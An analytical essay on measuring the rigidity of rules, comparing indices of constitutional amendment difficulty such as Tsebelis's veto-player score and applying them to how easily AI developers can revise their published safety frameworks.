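# Measuring the rigidity of rules: from constitutional amendment indices to AI safety frameworks

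## What it means for a rule to be rigid

The rigidity of a rule is how hard it is to change what the rule requires, by any route. Japan's constitution is relatively rigid. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all the members of each house of the legislature, and then the approval of a majority of voters in a referendum. The AI company Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is relatively easy to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the company's board approves it. The board must consult a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need its consent, and a new text can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

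Political scientists have spent decades trying to quantify the rigidity of rules, mostly in national constitutions, and they still disagree about whether the numbers predict how often a country amends its constitution. Since 2023, a dozen AI developers have published policies on the most dangerous abilities their models might acquire. The developers write, interpret and revise these policies themselves, and there is no accepted way to measure how firmly the policies bind them.

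### Rigidity and bindingness

Bindingness is how far a rule makes its author act differently than they otherwise would. Rigidity is one part of it, since a rule is a weak restraint if its author can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Compliance is another part, and an author can completely ignore a rule that is very hard to change.

In Honduras, the people in power disregarded a rule that nobody could lawfully change. The constitution limited presidents' terms and prohibited any amendment to that limit. In the introduction to his book *Changing the Rules*, the political scientist Tsebelis (2025) describes how President Manuel Zelaya sought a second term in 2009. Zelaya pressed ahead with a consultative vote on calling a constitutional convention, a route to change that the constitution did not provide, and ignored a Supreme Court injunction against it. The court and the military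 then conspired to arrest him and deport him to Costa Rica. In Tsebelis's view, neither side respected the constitution.

In the opposite case, a rule is easy to change but still binds its author. Suppose a shopkeeper has a sign promising a refund to any unhappy customer. She could take the sign down tonight, so the promise has almost no rigidity. But if she has paid every claim for thirty years, including those she wanted to refuse, the promise has bound her each time. The claims she wanted to refuse are binding occasions, which are times when a rule's author has to give something up to follow it. If a company has never faced such an occasion, its compliance is only weak evidence that it would keep a rule it wanted to break.

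Easy revision can also make a compliance record look better. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of its policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review of the company's own lapses. In one, it finished a round of model tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The version it issued with the review set the interval at six months. Anthropic explained, plausibly, that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. But testing every five months would break the old rule and satisfy the new one, so a compliance rate means little unless one knows how easily the author can change the rule.

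### How a rule's demands change

What a rule requires can change through formal amendment, informal change or wholesale replacement. In a formal amendment, the people with authority over the text alter it by following the amendment procedure, the written steps and approvals needed for a change. An attempt can fail at any step. Both houses of the US Congress passed the Equal Rights Amendment, on equality between the sexes, by the necessary two-thirds majorities in 1971 and 1972, but it did not then win the required approval of three quarters of the states.

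Informal change is a change in what a rule requires in practice while its text stays the same. In the 2022 Dobbs decision, the US Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion it had found in *Roe v. Wade*, though the Constitution's text had not changed. A breach is different because the rule still requires what it did before. The two can be hard to tell apart, as they were, again, in Honduras. Under heavy pressure from a president, the country's constitutional court ruled that the unamendable term limits were themselves unconstitutional because they violated international human rights. Formally this was interpretation, though Tsebelis calls the argument a flimsy pretext. The term limits were as rigid as a rule can be when judged by the amendment procedure alone, but less so once every route to change is counted.

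Replacement discards the whole document. Chile recently tried and failed twice to replace the constitution it had inherited from the Pinochet dictatorship, and the Greek colonels discarded theirs through a coup in 1967. Tsebelis classifies a change as a replacement by its procedure, not by how much of the text is new. A new constitution that copied the old one word for word would still be a replacement if the old one did not provide for the procedure that produced it. By the same test, a court ruling that transforms a country is still interpretation, and a trivial change made through the amendment procedure is still an amendment. Tsebelis uses "constitutional rigidity" to mean the difficulty of formal amendment. The wider sense, which covers every route, is the one that matters for a rule whose author also interprets it.

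Company policies fit this scheme badly in two ways. Anthropic's log lists a May 2025 revision that amended a single footnote and a February 2026 revision that the company describes as a comprehensive rewrite. Its current policy has one procedure for all changes, even discarding the whole policy. A rewrite under that procedure is an amendment by Tsebelis's procedural test but a replacement if judged by substance. A simple count of versions also treats the footnote change and the rewrite as equal. The question will come up again with other companies, since OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

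Interpretation is the other bad fit. A constitutional court is at least formally separate from the government whose acts it judges. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can propose changes to the policy, also makes the judgment calls on what it means. The wording can leave a lot of room for judgment. Until Anthropic clarified one of the policy's tests in April 2026, readers could take it to mean a doubling of the pace of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress, so a model could have passed the test on one reading and not on the other.

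### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models, judges whether one has reached a threshold, and applies the matching safeguards. Some safeguards keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others limit what users can do with the model, for instance by filtering requests.

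METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting a model's development, but all twelve provide for their own revision.

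OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the three frameworks that matter most here, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It addresses severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, contains the company's first Critical designation,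 for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs each threshold with two lists, one of the company's own plans and one of measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the second list unilaterally, and it describes the goals in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as public goals rather than hard commitments. Scoring every sentence of the policy as a rule would therefore overstate how much Anthropic has promised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgment on whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026)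 quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic based that declaration on what it expects from future models.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, sets Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant ones. Google recommends a level of security for the weights of models that reach a Critical level. It may go ahead with less security if it "otherwise" judges that adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. The document is vague about who makes such judgments, and refers to an "appropriate governance function" and "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

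The law has begun to regulate these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet this and European requirements. A duty to comply makes a breach more consequential, but it does less to make the rules rigid because the developer still chooses the thresholds it must respect.

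### Hurdles, outcomes and what a score can show

An index is a single number that a researcher builds from several separate observations. The weight of an observation (no relation to the weights of a model) is how much it counts toward the total. Suppose an index of constitutional rigidity has three items, each scored 1 if the constitution has the hurdle and 0 if it does not: a legislative supermajority ($x_1$), a second vote after an election ($x_2$) and a referendum ($x_3$). The score is

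$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3,$$

where the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. Country A has the supermajority and the second vote, and country B has only the referendum. With equal weights A scores 0.67 and B 0.33. If the researcher thinks referendums are the real obstacle and sets the weights at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, A drops to 0.4 and B rises to 0.6. The two constitutions have swapped places though neither has changed, so an index needs some defence of its weights beyond convenience.

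Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, for instance when two people score the same text independently. Google's phrase "appropriate corporate governance bodies" could lead to inconsistent scores, because one coder might record approval by the board and another might record the approving body as unknown. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. An index that counted the words in an amendment clause would be almost perfectly reliable but would have little validity as a measure of rigidity, because long clauses need not be demanding.

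Tsebelis limits his statistical work to democracies because, he argues, countries whose rulers ignore the constitution add noise and make the results less reliable. Including them also makes the results less valid, because a hurdle that powerful people can bypass does not measure how hard change is, however consistently coders record it. His solution is difficult to apply to AI. He can assume that democracies respect their constitutions, but whether a developer follows its framework is part of what researchers want to find out.

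Researchers can score a document's rigidity by grading how demanding its amendment procedure is or by counting the changes actually made. The second method usually uses the amendment rate, which is the number of formal changes divided by the years the document has been in force. The US Constitution, with 27 amendments in about 237 years, has a rate of roughly 0.11 amendments a year.

The legal scholar Marshfield, whom Tsebelis quotes as an opponent, prefers the amendment rate because it presumably reflects attitudes toward amending as well as the formal barriers. But a rate of zero can mean that nobody could get a change through or that nobody wanted one. In the United States, almost 12,000 failed proposals provide some independent evidence of demand, although Stohler and colleagues, who present that figure, argue that politicians use such proposals to advertise their positions. Hurdle scores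 omit informal change and how far the people who must approve a change agree with one another. For example, unanimity on a board of five like-minded directors may be easier to get than a bare majority in a divided parliament.

Tsebelis uses both kinds of measure. He scores the text, works out how often a constitution with that score should change, and then studies the gap between the expected and actual frequency. He calls this gap time inconsistency. He can estimate a normal rate of change because he has the constitutions of all the world's democracies to compare. There are little more than a dozen AI safety frameworks, and the oldest dates from September 2023, so any estimate of a normal rate for them would be shaky.

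A rigidity score does not measure whether a rule is good. The hurdles to amending the US Constitution protect its defects as well as its virtues. Tsebelis regrets that it does not give every vote for president equal weight, and he holds that only an amendment could fix this. Rigidity is a greater worry for AI companies, because they wrote their thresholds before anyone had built the models in question. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the 2026 rewrite by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that, on balance, honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments the company will not follow in practice. It also warns that other developers may treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Changes that strengthen a rule can also lower its rigidity score. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust the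 power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and an amendment rate counts that tightening the same way as a loosening.

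## Scoring the written amendment procedure

Most indices of constitutional rigidity work like checklists. Lutz (1994) built one in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, assigning points for each action that a procedure requires. He examined all the amendments in the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. New Zealand's ranked as the easiest to change, since a simple majority in a single chamber is enough. Albert, in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, reports that Lutz ranked the US Constitution as the hardest, but Tibbitts, in *Is the United States Constitution Too Difficult to Amend?*, reports that he ranked it second.

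Arend Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy*, a comparison of 36 countries, uses a simpler scheme. It sorts countries into four categories by the majority an amendment needs: an ordinary majority, something between that and two thirds, two thirds or its equivalent, and more than two thirds. Lijphart doesn't assign points, but he has to judge which procedures are equivalent, which is much like weighting them. Australia is in the top category even though its parliament can pass an amendment by simple majority. Lijphart presumably gives heavy weight to the referendum that follows, in which the amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and in most states. Albert lists eight countries in the top category, including Germany, Japan and the United States, and the scheme does not distinguish between them.

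Other researchers also count the participants. Dag Anckar and Lauri Karvonen surveyed amendment methods in the world's democracies, looking mainly at which political actors take part. Lorenz (2005), in *How to Measure Constitutional Rigidity*, combined the type of majority with the number of bodies that vote. Of the 39 constitutions she scored, Belgium's was the most rigid, followed by those of the United States and Bolivia, which tied. Bjørn Erik Rasch and Roger Congleton (2006) made two indices, one for how broad the agreement has to be and one for the number of veto players in central government, meaning people or bodies whose agreement is necessary for a change.

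### Two constitutions scored

The economist Rafael La Porta and colleagues (2004) used a rule simple enough to apply by hand, which Tsebelis quotes in full in the chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*. A constitution gets one point for each of these approvals that an amendment needs: a majority of the legislature, the head of state, voters in a referendum, a legislative supermajority of more than 66 percent, both houses, two successive legislatures, and a majority of the state legislatures.

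An amendment to the US Constitution needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. The president has no formal role. The score is therefore

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{legislature}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{supermajority}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{both houses}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{states}} = 4.$$

New Zealand scores 1, the lowest score on the four-point scale, because only the legislature's approval is counted. Even this score requires a judgment about royal assent, which every New Zealand statute needs and the governor-general gives as a matter of course. A coder who counted it as the head of state's approval would raise the score to 2.

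Anckar (2013), in *Hur kan konstitutionell rigiditet mätas?* ("How can constitutional rigidity be measured?"), sets out a more detailed list and gives his reasons for each value. His main items are these:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Simple majority in parliament | 0 |
| Three fifths or two thirds of parliament | 2 |
| More than two thirds of parliament | 3 |
| Referendum, simple majority | 2 |
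| Referendum, larger or double majority | 3 |
| Second chamber, or a joint sitting of two chambers | 0.5 |
| Second vote after an election or a long delay | 1 |
| Consent of a superior authority, such as a ruling monarch | 1 |

New Zealand scores 0. The United States is harder to place because state legislatures, and not voters, usually give the final approval. The same is true of Nigeria, and Anckar gives Nigeria the 3 points for a demanding referendum. On that treatment the US score is

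$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{second chamber}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{two thirds of Congress}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{three quarters of states}} = 5.5.$$

His examples run from 0 to 9, but he points out that the upper end is arbitrary, since a constitution's drafters could always add more hurdles. He had to imagine some of the examples in the top half of the scale, and most of the real constitutions he mentions are in the lower half.

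Anckar is also inconsistent in scoring amendments that need a large majority in each chamber. His worked examples count only the stricter majority, so Trinidad and Tobago, which requires three quarters of its lower house and two thirds of its senate, gets 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. But his table of points adds the scores for both majorities, which would give Trinidad and Tobago 5.5 and raise the United States to 7.5. The two-point difference equals what he awards for an ordinary referendum.

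### Choosing the weights

La Porta and colleagues give a second chamber the same weight as a referendum, while Anckar gives a referendum four times the weight of a second chamber. Anckar compares a constitution like Portugal's, which can be amended by two thirds of one chamber, with one like Colombia's, which needs a majority in each of two. Both score 2 under La Porta's rule, but Portugal's is more rigid under Anckar's, scoring 2 against 0.5.

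Anckar's reasons are sensible, though limited. He gives 2 points for raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds because this makes change noticeably harder, and only 1 for going from two thirds to three quarters because that step is less dramatic. Sierra Leone's parliament has to approve an amendment by two thirds at both its second and third readings, but he gives nothing for the repetition, since the same members vote again after a short interval. Denmark gets a point because an election comes between its two votes. He also adopts Lorenz's suggestion to award half points for a preliminary vote, such as the Argentine congress's decision to call a convention, on the grounds that a majority is easier to find for a draft.

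He does not claim these values are more than estimates, and he accepts that some arbitrariness is unavoidable. That arbitrariness can easily decide a ranking. Bulgaria requires three quarters of a single chamber, which is worth 3 points. Denmark requires simple majorities in two successive parliaments and then a referendum, which is worth 1 + 2 = 3, ignoring the monarch's formal assent. Scoring referendums half a point higher would put Denmark ahead, while scoring large majorities half a point higher would put Bulgaria ahead, and neither choice would be strange.

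Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, tried to derive the weights from the data. They recorded which of eight procedural features each of 37 countries in and around the European Union had. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a common pattern in how the features vary across countries and gives more weight to those that follow it closely.

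The factor analysis rated Denmark's amendment procedure the easiest of all 37, while Lorenz's index ties Denmark with Australia and Japan, just below the Netherlands and the three highest scorers. One likely reason is that very few countries in the sample have to dissolve parliament and hold an election before an amendment can pass. This requirement is one of the main things that make Denmark's constitution hard to change, but it is so rare that it had no real influence on the scores. Factor analysis gives more weight to a hurdle that varies along with other hurdles, which has little to do with how hard it is to clear. Scoring AI safety frameworks this way would create the same problem. If only one company needed an outside body's consent to change its policy, factor analysis would give that requirement very little weight, however independent the body was.

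### Weights taken from amendment rates

Another option is to estimate the weights from how often constitutions actually change. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton did this in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), on the view that neither the procedure nor the amendment record is sufficient on its own. They used regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In simplified form, the equation is

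$$a_i = \beta_1 p_{i1} + \beta_2 p_{i2} + \dots + \beta_k p_{ik} + \gamma z_i + e_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the amendment rate of constitution $i$ and each $p$ records one feature of its procedure. The term $z_i$ stands for other influences on reform, such as ethnic divisions and economic development, and $e_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Each $\beta$ is an estimate of how much faster or slower constitutions with that feature change, other things being equal, and so it can serve as the feature's weight.

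Using amendment rates to construct the scores spares the researcher from guessing how much weight to give a referendum relative to a second chamber. But nobody can then use the scores to show that rigid constitutions have fewer amendments, because the scores already depend on the amendment rate. Tsebelis calls this "affirming the consequent" and builds his own index from institutional rules alone.

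A simple case shows how misleading this circularity can be. Suppose that $k$ features of the procedure have no effect on amendment. A regression on $n$ constitutions will still find weights that appear to explain, on average, $k/(n-1)$ of the variation in amendment rates. With ten irrelevant features and 51 constitutions, that is 10/50, or 20 percent, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. This share grows as the sample shrinks. For the twelve AI developers that METR counted in December 2025, five irrelevant features would appear to explain, on average, 5/11, or 45 percent, of the variation in how often the companies revise their frameworks.

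The usual remedy is to estimate the weights on one set of cases and test them on another. A design like Lutz's, which begins with the American states and moves on to other countries, partly does this. But it relies on a given requirement being about equally hard to meet in both places, and a two-thirds vote may be much easier to win in a state where one party dominates than in a divided national parliament. Lorenz tried to apply his index to more countries but, according to Tsebelis, did not succeed.

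Ginsburg and Melton, two of the three scholars who devised the regression score, leave the amendment rate out of their later measure of rigidity in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They also admit that their earlier solution had flaws, an admission that Contiades and Fotiadou welcome in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016). Dropping the amendment rate removes the circularity but brings back the problem of choosing weights. It also does not guarantee that the scores predict anything. Tarabar and Young observe in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (2019) that rigidity measures often fail to correlate with amendment rates.

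### Alternative routes and protected clauses

Many constitutions have several amendment procedures, but a checklist is designed to score only one. In Benin, an amendment needs a three-quarters vote in parliament and then a referendum, but a four-fifths vote removes the need for the referendum. Anckar scores each route separately and keeps the higher result. Benin therefore gets 5 points (3 + 2) for the main route, rather than 3 for the four-fifths vote.

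This rule overstates the difficulty, because a second route can only make a constitution easier to change, yet Benin would score 5 with or without one. Using the easier route's score would understate the difficulty, since a government with 76 percent of the seats still has to win the referendum. The difficulty depends on who holds how many seats, which the constitution does not determine. Anckar accepts this and says he is classifying the most demanding outcome the rules allow, whatever happens in practice. The president of France, for example, can avoid a referendum by sending an amendment back to parliament, where it needs a three-fifths majority.

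Constitutions also protect some articles more than others. Anckar again counts the strictest procedure, except where it covers only a single subject. In St Vincent and the Grenadines, the referendum requirement covers basic rights, parliament, elections, public finance and other matters, so he treats it as the rule for the whole constitution. If a document has one heavily protected chapter and a hundred easily changed articles, a coder could reasonably score it by either the stricter or the easier procedure, but a single score will misstate how rigid part of the text is.

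Some articles cannot be amended at all. The French constitution forbids any change to the republican form of government, and the Turkish one protects the flag and the national anthem. Garoupa and Botelho cite a count of 742 past and present constitutions, of which 212 had at least one such provision. Points for votes and referendums cannot represent a rule of this kind, so they built a second index for limits on what an amendment may contain, whether the constitution states the limits or judges have inferred them. The two indices have a positive correlation of 0.45, so countries with harder procedures also tend to protect more content. Exceptions include the United Kingdom, which scores low on procedure and high on protected content, and Spain, which does the reverse. Garoupa and Botelho also combine the two indices into one, which puts the United Kingdom among the flexible countries and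 Spain among the rigid ones, and so hides the United Kingdom's high score for protected content and Spain's low one.

Even a single procedure with no exceptions can become harder to satisfy while its wording stays the same. Three quarters of the states meant ten out of 13 when the US Constitution took effect, and now means 38 out of 50. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, whom Albert cites, calculated that the modern equivalent of the original hurdle would be about 62 percent, or 31 states. A coder who records only "three quarters of the states" will give the same score in both periods. The political climate also affects how hard amendment is. About a century ago, Americans amended their constitution four times in less than a decade, and some members of Congress wanted to make the procedure stricter because they thought it had become too easy. Albert concludes that the text alone is too narrow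 a basis for judging difficulty.

Anckar and Lorenz deliberately leave politics out of their measure of rigidity. They know that a two-thirds majority in parliament is easier to assemble with two parties than with ten. But if the definition of rigidity included the number of parties, nobody could use the score to study how parties affect the use of an amendment procedure, because the score would already depend on the number of parties. This is a good reason to measure procedure separately, as long as nobody reads the score as the full difficulty of change in a particular year.

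### How far the indices agree

If these indices measured the same thing, they would rank countries in roughly the same order. Tsebelis compared seven of them with his own index, which combines the number of veto players with the majority each one needs. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if there is no relationship.

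| Index | Correlation with Tsebelis's index | p-value | Countries in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch and Congleton | 0.78 | below 0.001 | 17 |
| Lutz | 0.62 | 0.001 | 23 |
| Lorenz | 0.59 | below 0.001 | 34 |
| La Porta and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.004 | 41 |
| Lijphart | 0.23 | 0.252 | 26 |
| Anckar and Karvonen | 0.16 | 0.263 | 52 |
| Ginsburg and Melton | 0.09 | 0.450 | 66 |

The best matches are with indices that, like Tsebelis's, combine several kinds of hurdle, but these comparisons cover few countries. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.78 in a sample of 17 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.92. The interval for Lijphart's index runs from about −0.17 to 0.57, which is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Small sample size is a less likely explanation for the figure of 0.09, since that comparison covers the most countries.

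The other indices are not much more closely correlated with one another. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the existing indices, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5: Anckar and Karvonen with Lijphart, Lijphart with Lorenz, and Lorenz with Lutz. Lorenz's index correlated negatively with the regression-based score, which Tsebelis suspects is due to the social and economic variables in the regression.

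His more general explanation is that drafters can protect a constitution by requiring large majorities or the agreement of many bodies, and they tend to substitute one for the other. Of the countries where a single body decides, 89 percent require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 63 percent where two bodies decide and 52 percent where three do. An index that emphasises majorities will therefore score countries like Bulgaria higher, and one that emphasises the number of bodies will score countries like Denmark higher. This fits the pattern of disagreement well, and it means that much of the disagreement comes from the weights and would remain even if coders read every constitution correctly.

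Scores also depend on what researchers record. Garoupa and Botelho ran the same factor analysis on Ginsburg and Melton's data, which cover who can propose an amendment, who has to approve it and who acts last. The resulting scores had zero correlation with Garoupa and Botelho's own index of procedure. Romania was close to the top of one list and at the bottom of the other. Garoupa and Botelho suggest that scholars may have been measuring different things under the same name.

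The United States ranks near the top of most rankings because its constitution requires both large majorities and the agreement of many bodies, so it scores high under almost any weights. This consistency can make the method look more dependable than it is. The scores show that the US procedure is demanding, but whether it is the most demanding in the world, as is popularly claimed, depends on the weights used to compare it with close rivals such as Belgium. Ginsburg and Melton call the basis for that claim "shakier than one might imagine". The rankings are least stable for constitutions that rely heavily on one kind of hurdle, because their position depends almost entirely on how many points the researcher gives that hurdle.

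## Counting the actors who can block a change

Tsebelis bases his own index on veto players, the actors who can block a change. He introduced the idea in his 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* to compare how easily political systems produce new policies. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), he applied it to the constitutions of 94 democracies. *Changing the Rules* covers 103 because he slightly loosened his criteria for what counts as a democracy.

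### The core of a constitution

The core is the set of arrangements that nobody can overturn, given the amendment procedure and what the people using it want. (Constitutional lawyers also use "core" to mean the provisions that a constitution does not allow to be amended.) Tsebelis explains the first meaning in the chapter *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* with seven legislators on a line, but five are enough to illustrate it.

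Suppose five legislators favour presidential terms of four, five, six, seven and eight years respectively, and each prefers lengths closer to their favourite. If an amendment needs four votes and the term is now five years, no change can pass, because only three legislators want a longer term and only one wants a shorter one. The same is true of any term from five to seven years, so that range is the core. A four-year term is outside the core because four of the five legislators would vote to lengthen it.

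| Agreement needed | Core |
|---|---|
| Three of the five legislators | 6 years |
| Four of the five | 5 to 7 years |
| All five | 4 to 8 years |
| Four of the five, and a president who wants 10 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Four of the five, and a president who wants 6 years | 5 to 7 years |

In general, if $n$ legislators have favourite positions $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$ and an amendment needs $q$ votes, with $q$ more than half of $n$, the core runs from $x_{n-q+1}$ to $x_q$. Each extra vote required moves both ends outward by one legislator. A president who wants ten years extends the core because he will refuse to shorten a nine-year term, even if all five legislators want to. A president who wants six years does not change the core, because any change that four legislators support will suit him too.

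A demanding procedure can block change even when opinion shifts dramatically. Suppose the legislators who wanted six, seven and eight years come to want nine, ten and eleven. Under simple majority rule, they could raise a six-year term to nine. If they need four votes, they cannot raise it at all, because they need the vote of the colleague who still prefers five years.

Real constitutions cover many issues, and with two or more issues a simple majority usually has no core, because some majority will prefer an alternative to any given arrangement. Most referendums use simple majorities, so for referendums Tsebelis looks instead at the win-set, the alternatives that could beat the present arrangement. This is consistent with using the core, which is the set of arrangements whose win-set is empty.

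### Duplicate vetoes and alternative routes

The president who wants six years is an example of what Tsebelis calls absorption. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he shows that a veto makes no difference if its holder's position lies between those of the other veto players. To count veto players, he starts with the institutions that must agree, replaces an institution with its governing parties if they form a stable majority, and then drops any player who is absorbed.

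French presidents, for example, can refuse to sign the government's ordinances. This matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority are from the same camp. But when the socialist François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

An extra veto either expands the core or leaves it unchanged. A provision is safe only if every route to amendment fails, so an extra route can never expand the core. Suppose four legislators can amend the constitution with the consent of either the president who wants ten-year terms or an electorate that wants two-year terms. Terms of five to ten years are safe from the president's route, and terms of two to seven are safe from the electorate's. Only terms of five to seven years are safe from both.

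Reformers normally pick the route that suits their proposal. In Italy, two thirds of both chambers can pass an amendment outright, or simple majorities can pass it subject to a referendum. Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's reform reduced the powers of the Senate, and two thirds of the senators would not have accepted it, so he risked a referendum, in which voters rejected the reform.

### From the core to a score

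What the actors want depends on the subject and changes over time, and Tsebelis knows of no way to measure it across a hundred countries. He therefore bases his index on the procedure alone, which he calls an unfortunate compromise. His rules are as follows:

- For each popularly elected body that must approve an amendment, add the share of votes it needs, such as 0.5 for a simple majority. A referendum normally adds 0.5, and so does an elected president with a veto.
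- If an election must come between two votes, add the thresholds for both.
- For a second chamber, multiply the threshold by the difference between the two chambers' party compositions before adding it.
- Add 0.01 for each lesser obstacle, such as a quorum, a delay or a repeated vote in the same parliament.
- If there are several procedures, score the one the constitution lists first and subtract 0.01 for each alternative.
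- Ignore special procedures for particular articles.

The difference between chambers is the Euclidean distance

$$d = \sqrt{(x_1-x'_1)^2 + (x_2-x'_2)^2 + \dots + (x_n-x'_n)^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are party $i$'s shares of the seats in each chamber. If two parties split one chamber 50–50 and the other 60–40, the distance is about 0.14. If the chambers have identical compositions it is zero, and the second chamber adds nothing to the score.

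For the United States, the distance between the House and the Senate at the end of 2013 was 0.123. The score is

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{2}{3}}_{\text{House}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.123}_{\text{Senate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{3}{4}}_{\text{states}} - \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{two alternatives}} + \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{all members count}} = 1.489.$$

The deductions are presumably for the option of using conventions to propose or ratify an amendment. The final 0.01 is for a majority based on all members of each house, not just those present.

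The average score is 0.89, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.29. The chapter gives the maximum as 1.85, but the highest score in the book's *Appendix II* is Denmark's 1.51, followed by Liberia's and the United States'. Denmark gets 0.5 for each of two successive parliaments, 0.5 for a referendum, and 0.01 because 40 percent of the electorate must vote yes. Garoupa and Botelho's factor analysis rated this same procedure the easiest of 37. Bulgaria, which ties with Denmark on Anckar's scale, scores only 0.77.

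Denmark's lead is so large because Tsebelis adds the thresholds together. An extra elected body usually adds 0.5, while raising one chamber's threshold from a half to three quarters adds only 0.25. These values do not follow from the theory of the core. In the example of the presidential term, requiring a fourth vote widened the core by two years, while adding the president who wanted six years left it unchanged.

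The adjustments of 0.01 are harder to defend. Tsebelis adds only 0.01 for the requirement that an Australian amendment win a majority in most states, though the states can defeat a proposal that most Australians want. He also adds 0.01 when a majority must be of all members rather than of those voting, yet his 2000 article shows how demanding that can be. If a fraction $a$ of the members are absent, half of all members is $0.5/(1-a)$ of those voting. With a quarter absent, the threshold rises from half to two thirds of those voting, an increase of about 0.17.

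Scoring the procedure listed first makes the result depend on the order of the text. Italy scores 1.095 because its constitution puts the referendum route first. If the two-thirds route came first, the same rules would score about 0.79, roughly one standard deviation lower.

The index also omits absorption almost entirely. Its treatment of second chambers approximates absorption, but uses seat shares instead of policy positions. If the electorate's views lie between those of the two chambers, a referendum is redundant in theory but still adds 0.5 to the score. Tsebelis acknowledges this problem.

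### What rigidity is supposed to guarantee

A large core should make amendments small as well as rare. Suppose the president's term is now three years, which is shorter than any of the five original legislators wants. A simple majority could raise it to almost nine years, since the legislator who wants six would prefer anything under nine to three. If an amendment needs four votes, the legislator who wants five years has to agree, and the longest term that could pass falls to just under seven. With unanimity, it falls to just under five.

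A small core makes change possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a country may be content with a constitution it could easily amend. Tsebelis therefore expects flexible constitutions to have more amendments on average but also to differ more from one another. India, which scores 0.56, has amended its constitution more than a hundred times since 1950, while Spain, which scores about 0.66, has done so only a handful of times since 1978. Rigid constitutions should vary much less, because they should all have low amendment rates.

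Tsebelis is inconsistent about how rigidity relates to amendment. The summary of *Changing the Rules* calls strict procedures a necessary condition for amendments to be rare and minor, and one passage in the 2021 article calls rigidity necessary but not sufficient. Taken literally, this would mean that no flexible constitution could go for long without frequent amendments, yet Spain's has. The article's conclusion instead calls rigidity sufficient but not necessary, which is what follows from the theory. Equivalently, flexibility is necessary but not sufficient for frequent and significant amendment.

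### Mexico and the missing preferences

Mexico is hard to reconcile with even the consistent version of the claim. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers of Congress and a majority of the states, which gives a score of 1.21, more than one standard deviation above the average. Yet, as Velasco-Rivera points out in *The Politics of Constitutional Rigidity*, Mexico's constitution is one of the most frequently amended in the world, even though its amendment rules resemble those of the United States.

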